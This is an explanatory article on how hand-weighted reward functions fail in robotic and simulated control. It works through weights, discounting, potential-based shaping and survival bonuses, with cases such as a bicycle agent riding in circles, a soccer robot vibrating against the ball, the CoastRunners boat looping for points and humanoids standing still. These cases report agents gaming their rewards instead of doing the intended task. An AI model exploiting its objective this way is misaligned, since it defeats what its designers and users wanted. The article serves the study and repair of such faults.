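# How hand-weighted reward functions fail in robotic and simulated control

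## What a weighted-sum reward is and how its weights set the behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent might control a walking robot, a robot arm or a simulated car. At each short time step, it reads its situation (joint angles, speed, the position of an object), takes an action, such as setting a torque at each motor, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function calculates this number. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. In current robotics, the policy is usually a neural network, and most of the training happens in simulation because learning to walk takes a very large number of attempts.

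An engineer usually writes the reward function for a robot or simulated machine by listing the quantities that seem to matter, giving each one a weight and adding them up. Many robots that work well learned from a weighted sum like this, but so did agents that went round in circles to collect a small bonus and agents that stood still because every movement added more penalty than reward.

### Returns, discounting and early endings

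Training usually runs in episodes, each a single attempt at the task, such as one drive to a destination or twenty seconds of walking. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe how any definition of the return ranks all possible policies. Even a perfect learner can only deliver the highest-ranked policy.

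Most algorithms also discount later rewards. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none. For tasks with a natural end, Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to the learner and leave it out when determining which behaviour a reward function favours. The learner still uses the discounted sum, which can rank behaviours differently from the undiscounted sum.

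An episode can end early, at a fall or a crash, after which the agent receives no further rewards or penalties. Ending early therefore lowers the agent's total reward if the remaining steps would have added to it, but raises the total if they would have brought mostly penalties. In the second case, a policy that falls immediately can score higher than one that keeps trying to stay upright. Designers guard against this with a one-time penalty at termination or with a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step the agent keeps going.

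### The sum and its terms

The general form is

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

where each r on the right is a term, one measured quantity at the current step, and each w is the weight on that term. A positive weight pays for the quantity and a negative weight charges for it. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, describe this linear combination as a common approach for walking robots. The quantities they list include the gap between commanded and actual velocity, the body's vertical speed, its rates of roll and pitch, joint torques, mechanical power, and how abruptly the action changes from one step to the next. They know of no general rules for defining the terms. One common habit is to pass an error e through a function such as exp(−c·e²), which equals 1 when the error is zero and sinks toward 0 as it grows. The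 weight on such a term is then the most it can pay in one step.

*HLO-AMP* (2026) lists eleven reward terms for a humanoid robot that walks and handles objects. One rewards progress through the stages of the task, with a weight of 10, and another gives a survival bonus of 5 per step. The other nine are penalties, including ones for slipping feet, jerky commands, joints near their limits and contact forces above 6,000 newtons.

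If the designer rewards the agent only for success, learning may never start, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. If it never succeeds, every episode returns the same number and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *RoboBallet* (2025), which trains several robots to reach a set of targets together, gives this as the standard reason for partial credit, where the designer also rewards the agent for moving closer. The reward for moving closer is a shaping term, which measures something the designer values only as a way to lead the learner toward the goal. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated tasks for robots in space, builds all its reward functions this way, with positive terms for successive subgoals (approach the object, turn the gripper, make contact) and penalties for unsafe or wasteful motion.

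*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a tradeoff between making a reward easy to learn from and making it specify the right behaviour. Partial credit makes learning easier but may encourage behaviour the designer didn't intend, while a reward that specifies the intended behaviour may be too sparse to learn from. Some methods partly avoid this tradeoff. Potential-based shaping adds a term that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. *RoboBallet* uses no shaping. After a failed episode, its algorithm adds an imaginary copy in which some of the targets lay on the path the robots actually took, so the copy counts as a success to learn from. This worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward, but hand-shaped sums remain common.

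Leaving a quantity out of the sum gives it a weight of zero. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a simulator can easily compute the distance to an object from known positions, whereas judging whether a surface is clean requires other evidence. A reward that includes only easily computed quantities does not penalise the controller for neglecting anything else.

### A weight is a price

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain linear weighting with a mine. Different ways of running the mine yield different amounts of several minerals. Multiply the kilos of each mineral by its price, add up, and the total is the value of that way of running it. Reward weights work in the same way. Because the weights are the same at every step, they can come outside the sum over steps:

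return = w1·(total of r1) + ... + wn·(total of rn)

The ranking therefore depends on each term's weight times the amount of that term a policy collects over the whole episode, and the weight alone is a poor guide to a term's importance. In the table of *HLO-AMP*, the smallest weight by far is the one on squared joint torque, 0.0005. If torque is in newton-metres, a single joint exerting 100 of them incurs a penalty of 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5 per step, which cancels the entire survival bonus.

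The duration of a reward matters as much as its units. Suppose a robot arm earns 0.1 for every step it spends near a target and 50 for touching it, which ends the episode. The touch is worth 500 times as much as a step of hovering, but over a 1,000-step episode, hovering throughout earns 100, while arriving near the target at once and touching it at step 200 earns only 20 + 50 = 70. Discounting at γ = 0.99 reverses the order, because later steps count for little. Hovering then earns about 10 and touching about 15. The discount factor and the episode length therefore also affect how the reward terms trade off, although neither appears in a table of weights.

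The length of a time step has a similar effect. A controller that acts 100 times a second incurs a per-step penalty twice as often as one that acts 50 times a second, but either incurs the penalty for a crash only once. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses fixed, hand-tuned sums of penalties for a flying robot. It multiplies each step's penalty by the length of the step, which keeps the running penalties per second the same at any control rate.

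Only the ratios between weights affect how policies rank. Doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves the order of policies unchanged. But a ratio is hard to set when it compares unlike things, such as metres of progress and falls. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers set these ratios by trial and error partly because they lack a principled way to weigh quantities in different units. They suggest expressing everything in money where possible, which for driving is more often than one might expect. Government agencies, for instance, already put a financial value on small reductions in the risk of death, but there is no such figure for the jerkiness of a robot's ankle.

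### Standing, walking and running

An invented example shows how a single weight can select the behaviour. Suppose a legged robot has three policies open to it, and the designer rewards distance and charges for energy and falls:

return = metres − w·kJ − 100·falls

The reward adds 1 for each metre travelled and subtracts 100 for each fall. The energy weight w is not yet fixed. Fall counts are averages per episode, so 0.3 means three falls in ten episodes.

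| Policy | Metres | kJ | Falls | Return | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking | 100 | 20 | 0.01 | 99 − 20w | 79 | 39 | −21 |
| Running | 300 | 120 | 0.3 | 270 − 120w | 150 | −90 | −450 |

Running gives the highest reward at w = 1, walking at w = 3 and standing at w = 6. The best behaviour changes from running to walking at w = 1.71, where their rewards are equal (270 − 120w = 99 − 20w). It changes from walking to standing at w = 4.95, where the reward for walking falls to 0, the same as for standing (99 − 20w = 0).

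Changing the weight between switching points doesn't change which policy is best. Moving w from 2 to 4.5 leaves the walk the same, while moving it from 1.70 to 1.72 cuts the distance from 300 metres to 100. Roijers and colleagues describe this geometrically. Each policy's return is a straight line when plotted against the weight, the best achievable return follows the upper edge of all the lines, and the best policy changes only at the corners of that edge. Real robots have far more than three gaits, so some changes will probably be gradual, but this isn't guaranteed.

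A weighted sum can also exclude a behaviour altogether. Suppose the robot can also jog, covering 180 metres for 70 kJ with 0.05 falls. The jog's return is 175 − 70w. At w = 1.71, where running and walking tie at about 65, the jog returns about 55. Running beats it at lower weights, and walking beats it at higher ones. A designer who likes the jog best cannot get it by changing the energy weight alone. Changing the penalty for a fall might help, and so might a formula that is not a plain sum. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with a mine owner who prefers a site yielding some of both minerals, even though at any pair of prices one of the two specialised sites is worth more.

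### Three kinds of failure

The same unwanted behaviour in a trained robot can have different causes, though the weights are an obvious one to check. For example, a robot that stands still may be behaving exactly as its reward specifies.

A wrong optimum is an unwanted behaviour that earns the highest return under the reward function. Standing at w = 6 is an example, since the walk that the designer wanted earns −21 and doing nothing earns 0. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) reports a small experiment with separate penalties for time spent, accelerating forward and accelerating backward. In three of the six settings, the weight on time was zero, and in all three the agent learned never to accelerate. The remaining terms only penalised acceleration, so never accelerating earned zero, the highest possible return, and a better algorithm could not have helped.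 More training only brings the agent closer to a wrong optimum. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Because the return is high at a wrong optimum, detecting the fault requires a separate task metric, which measures the success that the designer cares about. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to track success, safety violations and each reward term separately, alongside the total.

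A learner is stuck in a local optimum when the reward ranks the wanted behaviour above its current one, but every small change to its current policy lowers the return. With w = 3, a sound walk earns 39, but a robot's first attempts at walking might cover 1 metre, use 5 kJ and end in a fall one time in five, for a return of 1 − 15 − 20 = −34. Standing still earns 0, so the algorithm learns to stand. *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments* (2026) guards against this by giving the snake's forward speed a weight of 10, and joint speed and mechanical work weights of only 0.002 and 0.005. Early in training, when the snake barely moves, larger penalties could dominate the sum and leave it stationary.

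A robot whose reward favours the wrong behaviour can look the same as one that hasn't learned the behaviour its reward favours. To tell them apart, someone has to measure the return of the wanted behaviour, using a hand-written controller or a better-trained policy, and compare it with the agent's return. If the wanted behaviour scores lower, the reward needs changing. If it scores higher, the reward may be fine, and a better starting policy or more exploration may be enough.

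In the third failure, the reward correctly ranks success highest, but its penalty for failure is so small that it also ranks a policy that often fails above safe inaction. If w is still 3 and the robot uses 20 kJ to walk its 100 metres, with a probability p of falling at the end, the return is 40 − 100p. Walking therefore scores higher than standing, which returns zero, whenever p is below 0.4. Knox and colleagues call such a break-even value an indifference point and propose comparing it with the risk that people would accept. If the robot's owner would rather leave it switched off than see it fall more than once in fifty walks, the penalty for a fall has to be 40 ÷ 0.02 = 2,000, twenty times what the designer chose.

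That correction can bring the local optimum back. At 2,000 per fall, a beginner that covers the same distance but falls in half its episodes earns 40 − 1,000 = −960 on average, so standing still looks much better. Knox and colleagues discuss the same objection for driving, where a heavy crash penalty may teach a car that cannot yet drive safely to stay where it is. They suggest that the learner could start from a reasonably good policy, or that the penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the driving improves, although the second option means training for a while with a penalty the designer knows is too low.

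## Bonuses collected by going in circles: the bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat race

An agent that earns only penalties early in training needs some reward within its reach, and designers usually supply one with a shaping term. Animal trainers do the same. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. Its owner rewards it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and then for picking them up. The owner can stop rewarding the early steps once the dog knows them, but a fixed reward function keeps rewarding them throughout training. A simulated bicycle rider, a soccer robot and a boat in a video game all learned to collect such rewards repeatedly without finishing the task.

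### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The balancing stage needed only one reward term, a penalty for falling over. Randløv (1998) describes this stage in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. In one run, none of the first 151 attempts got further than 7 metres. On average, the agents fell about 500 times before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

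A penalty for falling gives the agent no reason to ride anywhere in particular. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding toward the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalize riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They point out that this behaviour earned reward, and that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is also physically very stable.

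As an invented example, suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the rider gets 1 point for every metre closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A rider circling with a radius of 30 metres gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half, so each lap earns about 60 points. Seventeen laps earn about 1,020 points, more than riding straight to the goal. Adding a 500-point bonus for arrival only raises the number of laps needed to 26.

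The obvious fix is to penalize retreat, but the penalty per metre has to equal the reward for progress to stop circling from paying off without creating a new distortion. With a penalty of 0.50 per metre, a lap still earns 30. At 1 per metre, which matches the reward for progress, it earns nothing. At 1.50 per metre, a lap loses 30, but so does a rider who has to go back 60 metres to get round a fence, so the reward discourages useful detours.

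Whether circling is a wrong optimum also depends on discounting. Without discounting, it clearly is if the episode is long enough. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per metre ridden, riding straight earns about 100 and endless circling only about 36, because the straight rider makes progress all the time. A learner could still end up circling because the circle is so stable, but the learning would then be at least partly at fault.

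In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the designer adds a reward for balancing that eventually outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, and the rider circles because turning toward the goal risks a fall. That could happen, but it is a different fault, and it fits poorly with Randløv's description of a balancing stage that had no bonus.

Randløv and Alstrøm did get their agent to a target 1,000 metres away, using one neural network for balancing and another for steering. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) describes this result and adds that, some twenty years later, Le and Chung used newer algorithms to train a single agent to do both without shaping. Shaping may therefore be unnecessary with a stronger learning algorithm.

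### The soccer robot

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar fault in a robot that was supposed to learn soccer. Because possession matters in soccer, the robot's designers added a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible, and made no attempt to score.

Parr notes that such rewards are hard to balance. Suppose a goal is worth 100, a touch is worth 1, and the robot can manage five touches a second. Vibrating against the ball for 20 seconds then earns as much as a goal. Cutting the touch reward to 0.1 stretches this to 200 seconds, but a mediocre player may still take longer than that to score. A reward small enough to be harmless over a whole match may be too small to teach a beginner to approach the ball. A better repair is to reward the robot when it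 gains the ball and subtract the same amount when it loses the ball, so that repeated touching adds nothing to its total.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced.

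The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle and timed its laps to hit each target just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its average score was still 20% above that of human players, and higher than a boat could achieve by completing the course normally, so a better learner would presumably have circled more efficiently. Of the three cases, the boat race most clearly shows a reward function whose optimum is the wrong behaviour, because OpenAI directly compared the scores of the wanted and unwanted behaviour.

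OpenAI suggests several repairs but gives no results for any of them. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could rate its episodes, and OpenAI thinks very little of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could infer a sensible reward from many similar games, though it might generalize wrongly. For example, if leaving the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, the agent may treat it as unimportant somewhere more dangerous.

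DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. That is reasonable for the game's design, but in OpenAI's experiment the score was the whole reward. Someone would therefore have to write a reward for finishing before a better form of shaping could protect it.

### Shaping with a potential

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes the common mechanism. If an agent earns a positive reward in some area and pays nothing to leave it, going back there many times is profitable. Ng and colleagues found a general way to set the price of leaving. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus the shaping term

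F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the learner already uses. Over three steps, starting in state 0, the discounted shaping terms add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The bonuses form a telescoping sum, in which the potentials of the states in between cancel. After N steps, only γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains, whatever path the agent took between the two states. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop ends at the potential where it began, so its bonuses sum to zero. For the soccer robot, Φ could be 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise, which gives the equal reward and penalty described above.

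With discounting, the shaping reward for a single step can be misleading even though the total is correct. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rider who stands still 1,000 metres away receives 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 at every step. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000. A rider who reaches the goal, where the potential is 0, also collects 1,000 from the shaping terms. Standing still therefore has no advantage, but a learner that considers only the next few steps may not find this out.

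The same sum shows why the best policy stays the same:

shaped return = original return + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is the same for every policy, so it cannot change how the policies rank. In a task that never ends, the other term approaches zero as N grows, provided the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return then shifts by the same amount.

Parr gives the argument for single actions, which also covers random environments. Let Q(s, a) be the highest average return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in the state, the best action is still the best.

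### What the guarantee requires

Episodes that end need more care, because policies can finish in states with different potentials. Grześ constructs a case with two possible endings, the first with an ordinary reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. An agent one step away from both should choose the first. With shaping, it gets 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, if we leave out the potential of its current state, which is common to both. At γ = 0.99 that is about 110 against 990, and the second ending gives the higher return for any γ above 10/99.

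Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where an episode ends, even if it ends only because time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. An earlier proposal, to drop the shaping term on the last step, doesn't work because the states just before the end can have the same misleading differences in potential.

Under this rule, potential-based shaping can't make arriving better than falling. Suppose the bicycle's potential is the number of metres gained since the start, and ignore discounting. A rider who falls after 100 metres has collected 100 and loses it all on the last step, just as a rider who arrives after 1,000 metres loses all 1,000. The ordinary reward has to favour arriving, with a bonus for reaching the goal or a penalty for falling.

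The shaping term does not change the ranking, but it gives the rider partial credit long before it first reaches the goal. Parr explains that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. With that potential, a learner that starts with all its estimates at zero would have the right estimates from the beginning. But a designer who knew that function would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. A bad guess can waste a lot of exploration, although it does not change which policy is best.

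Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping term depends only on the states and the action but lacks the potential form, it changes the best policy in at least one environment. Such a term may be harmless on a particular robot, but the designer has no general guarantee and has to check. Shaping without the guarantee also caused problems for a robot arm meant to stack Lego bricks, and Knox and colleagues call such shaping unsafe in their review of driving research.

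### A test on a running humanoid

Robotics looks like an exception to the claim in Parr's slides that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues observed in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most successful robot learning still used direct shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for being in a good state. Earlier tests of potential-based shaping had mostly used grid-worlds, in which an agent moves between squares, or systems with few moving parts.

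The researchers trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run, controlling ten leg joints and holding its arms still. The baseline reward was mainly for matching the commanded forward and turning speeds, with weights of 10 and 5. It included small penalties for effort and jerky commands, and a penalty of 100 for ending the episode, for example by tipping over. They added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and legs that stay symmetrical and don't twist inward. They trained ten policies with the baseline alone, ten with direct shaping and ten with the same terms used as potentials, and compared them on the baseline reward so that the shaping terms couldn't inflate the result.

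All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The potential version got a higher return sooner, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

Direct and potential-based shaping differed more when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With heavier direct terms, the policy matched the shaping target more closely but ran worse. The upright-torso term harmed running the most, since a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based terms worked across a much wider range of weights. Even at the tuned weights, direct shaping held the body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designers had guessed, while the potential-based version ran at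 0.639 metres.

The baseline policies tended to run with their legs turned inward, and often ended the episode during fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think the inward stance gave more sideways stability early in training and then persisted. That would make it a local optimum, which fits the slightly higher baseline return of the potential version. In this case, shaping seems to have helped the learner avoid a stance that the reward itself does not favour.

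The experiment doesn't quite test the theorem, however, because training was unstable with the proper discount factor in the shaping term. Jeon and colleagues used 1 there instead and kept 0.99 in the learning algorithm, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Since Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals [γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)·Φ(s′), the altered term is a proper potential term plus a direct reward for Φ at 1 − γ of its strength, here one hundredth. Raising the weight tenfold increases that direct reward to only a tenth of the original Φ. Its small size and the cancelling of the potential part probably explain some of the tolerance to badly chosen weights. A designer can get most of the practical benefit without the exact guarantee, but a large enough weight would bring the old problem back.

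### Learning how much to trust the shaping term

Later in 2023, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues argued in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that potential-based shaping is often a poor remedy. They reported settings in which it significantly impairs performance. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that Jeon and colleagues used, estimate from sampled episodes how a small change to the policy would change the return, then adjust the policy to increase it. Gupta and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the average of these estimates unchanged and can make individual estimates noisier. For Q-learning, another common method, they cited Wiewiora's earlier proof that the shaping is equivalent to starting from different initial value estimates.

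This fits the small gain in speed on the humanoid. It is also consistent with the lower variance there, because Jeon and colleagues measured differences between finished training runs, while the proof is about noise in single updates. Practical algorithms also rely on learned estimates of future reward, which shaping may make easier or harder to learn.

Gupta and colleagues propose optimizing the reward on two levels. The designer supplies a primary reward, such as 1 for reaching the goal, and an auxiliary reward that contains the hints. In its simplest form, the training reward is

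training reward = f + a·(primary reward) + b·(auxiliary reward)

where f is an extra learned function of the state and action. The inner level trains a policy on this mixture. The outer level measures the resulting policy by the primary reward alone and adjusts f, a and b to improve that result. If the hints lead the agent into circles, the outer level can reduce b, if necessary to zero. For the soccer robot, this would mean judging each way of paying for touches by the goals that the trained robot scores.

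The outer level could also ignore the hints every time, which would bring back the difficulty of learning from rare rewards. To discourage this, the method also adjusts the discount factor used in training and penalises high values of it. With a low discount factor, an agent can only do well if the mixture gives useful feedback quickly. A reward of −1 at every step before the goal, for example, is frequent but not useful, because it doesn't indicate which way to go.

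Gupta and colleagues found that the method consistently produced high-performing policies, even with misleading auxiliary rewards, on tasks ranging from small problems to simulated control with many variables. Unlike a fixed potential, it requires calculating how a change in the reward would alter the outcome of an entire training process, and the theory assumes that the inner training settles on a stable policy. The method also treats the primary reward as correct. If that reward were the CoastRunners score, the outer level would favour whatever mixture best taught the boat to circle.

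## Simulated walkers that stand still for the survival bonus

A simulated walker can collect a survival bonus by standing still, unlike the agents that went in circles, which had to keep moving to collect their bonuses. Designers include the survival bonus because an untrained walker that falls over immediately learns little about walking. The walker may never take a step if the bonus is too large, but it may throw itself to the ground if the bonus is too small or penalties outweigh it.

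### The standard reward

Much of the research on learned walking uses a few standard bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, among them a one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant and a humanoid with 17 motors. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, give the reward per step for Humanoid-v1, the version in OpenAI's Gym collection of tasks:

r = v − 0.1·‖a‖² − 0.0000005·‖F‖² + 5

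v is the forward speed, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands, and ‖F‖² is the sum of the squared contact forces. The humanoid gets the survival bonus of 5 only while the centre of its body is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground.

The survival bonus is by far the easiest part of the reward to earn. With these weights, the humanoid would have to run at 5 metres per second to get as much reward for its speed as for not having fallen. Farama Foundation's *MO-Humanoid* lists a slightly higher speed weight, 1.25, for the current Humanoid-v5, which would lower that speed to 4 metres per second. The control cost hardly matters. Each motor command in that version lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so running all 17 motors at full strength subtracts 0.1 × 17 × 0.16 = 0.27 per step.

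### Five thousand points for standing still

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that a humanoid that stands still throughout gets 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the torques that keep it upright. If it topples forward at the very end, it gets slightly more than 5,000.

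The algorithm trains a policy that is a table of numbers, which converts sensor readings directly into motor commands without a neural network. It picks a random change to the table, runs one episode with the change added and one with it subtracted, and moves the table toward the version that scored higher. Each round averages many of these comparisons. With the standard reward, the algorithm found policies that stood still for a thousand steps.

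Mania and colleagues call these policies "likely local optima", and their results support this. The same algorithm later found policies that averaged more than 11,500 points on the standard reward, so running scores far higher than standing still.

The algorithm stayed at 5,000 because nearly every change toward walking lowered the score. Suppose a change to the standing policy makes the humanoid move forward at 1 metre per second until it falls. It now earns about 6 per step instead of 5, but if it falls at step 200, its total is only 1,200. To beat standing, it has to stay up for at least 834 of the 1,000 steps, and first attempts at walking rarely last that long. In general, with a bonus of b per step and an extra v per step from moving, the walker has to survive for more than b/(b + v) of the episode.

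Mania and colleagues suspect that designers added the survival bonus for policies that choose their actions partly at random. The randomness keeps such an agent moving, so its reward needs to encourage staying upright more than moving. The policies Mania and colleagues trained always gave the same command for the same sensor readings and could hold a single pose.

To fix this, they subtracted the bonus from every step during training but kept it when scoring the finished policies. Standing then earned slightly less than zero, while a short stagger forward could earn a positive reward. In a test with 100 random seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time. Some of the slower runs produced humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, so standing was not the only local optimum. Four years later, *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and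 Short Episodes* (2022) reported the same behaviour in Humanoid-v2, which stood on the spot until time ran out. That study also subtracted the bonus of 5 during training.

However, subtracting the bonus can change which policy is best. Ignoring the small costs, a humanoid that moves at 3 metres per second for the full 1,000 steps scores 8,000 with the bonus, while one that sprints at 6 metres per second and falls after 600 steps scores 6,600. Without the bonus, the scores are 3,000 and 3,600, so the sprinter ranks higher. The Farama Foundation describes the goal of the task as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, and the bonus provides part of the incentive not to fall. Scoring the finished policies with the full reward, as Mania and colleagues did, would at least reveal the problem.

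### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the survival bonus for Walker2D, a two-legged body in the PyBullet simulator. The walker's reward also includes forward speed and penalties for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. They trained it with TD3, an algorithm that learns to estimate future reward and adjusts the policy to raise the estimate. They did ten runs with each of three bonuses and tested all the policies without any bonus, so that a policy could not score well just by staying upright.

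PyBullet's default survival bonus of 1 gave much better results than no bonus or a bonus of 5. With no bonus, the walkers fell forward because a basic gait was too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, they balanced but never stepped forward.

The break-even rule gives the same pattern. If moving adds 1 per step, a walker with no survival bonus scores more by moving than by standing still, even if it dives forward and falls at once. With a bonus of 1 per step, it has to stay up for more than 500 of 1,000 steps to outscore standing still, and with a bonus of 5, for more than 833. Discounting at 0.99, the factor Reda and colleagues used, lowers these thresholds to about 70 and 180 steps but doesn't change their order.

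Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local optima. For the large bonus this is very plausible, since a walker that keeps walking also collects the bonus. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They had the policy choose target angles for the joints instead of torques, with a simple controller moving each joint toward its target. One fixed set of angles was then enough to stand, and training got stuck there more easily. They avoided this by starting Walker2D in a wider range of poses for the first 180,000 steps and then returning to the usual starting pose. This worked without changing the bonus, which suggests that the problem was in the learning rather than the reward.

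This result comes from one body and one algorithm, and Reda and colleagues caution that other algorithms may respond differently. A bonus of 1 is not generally safe, because its effect depends on how much reward the robot can get by moving.

A humanoid in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) behaved much like the walkers with no bonus. It learned to reach a target by lunging toward it at full speed and collapsing on arrival. When the training also accounted for how long it stayed at the target, it slowed down in time to keep its balance.

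### When falling over pays

Heavy penalties can make a robot stand still, but only if standing still incurs little penalty. If the robot loses points at every step whatever it does, its best option may be to end the episode. In the invented example below, a clumsy robot loses 2 points per step and a skilled one gains 1.

| Behaviour | Reward per step | Steps | Plain sum | Clipped at zero | Bonus of 3 per step | 200 off for a fall |
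|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying up clumsily | −2 | 1,000 | −2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| Falling at once | −2 | 10 | −20 | 0 | 10 | −220 |
| Walking well | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Under the plain sum, a simulated walker that cannot yet walk well improves its score a hundredfold by falling at once. Falling is a local optimum here, because walking well scores higher still. If even the best walk lost points at every step, falling at once would score highest despite being the wrong behavior.

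The typical sign is a reward that rises toward zero while episodes get shorter. A user of NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Lab describes this in a forum post, *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*. The robot flung its legs so wildly that it touched the ground and the simulator reset it immediately. The post doesn't establish the cause, but negative rewards would be the first thing to check.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that, in general, learning algorithms usually count all reward after an episode ends as zero, so positive rewards push the agent to survive and negative rewards push it to end the episode, whatever the designer meant to encourage. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can therefore change which policy is best, unless all episodes last equally long.

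A survival bonus can also arise in imitation learning, where a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's movements from the agent's, and the agent earns more for movements that look like the expert's. Let D be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a movement came from the expert. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus. Another, log(D), is never positive, so it penalizes the agent for every step.

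The positive version of the reward can make an agent put off finishing. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, earning rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. An agent that steps back from state 2 to state 1 gets almost nothing for that move but can then earn the 0.30 again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns a total of 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the direct route.

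The same bias can make a learned reward look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every movement, so the agent got the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. On the hopper, the agent still reached a score of about 1,000, a third of the expert's. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. They solved this by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing it at zero. The arm then learned to imitate the demonstrations.

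Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap* that simulators also stop episodes after a fixed number of steps, but only to save computation. If the algorithm treats this cutoff as a failure, it wrongly counts the reward the robot would have earned afterwards as zero. Reda and colleagues got significantly better results when they corrected this error.

### Clipping, penalties and bigger bonuses

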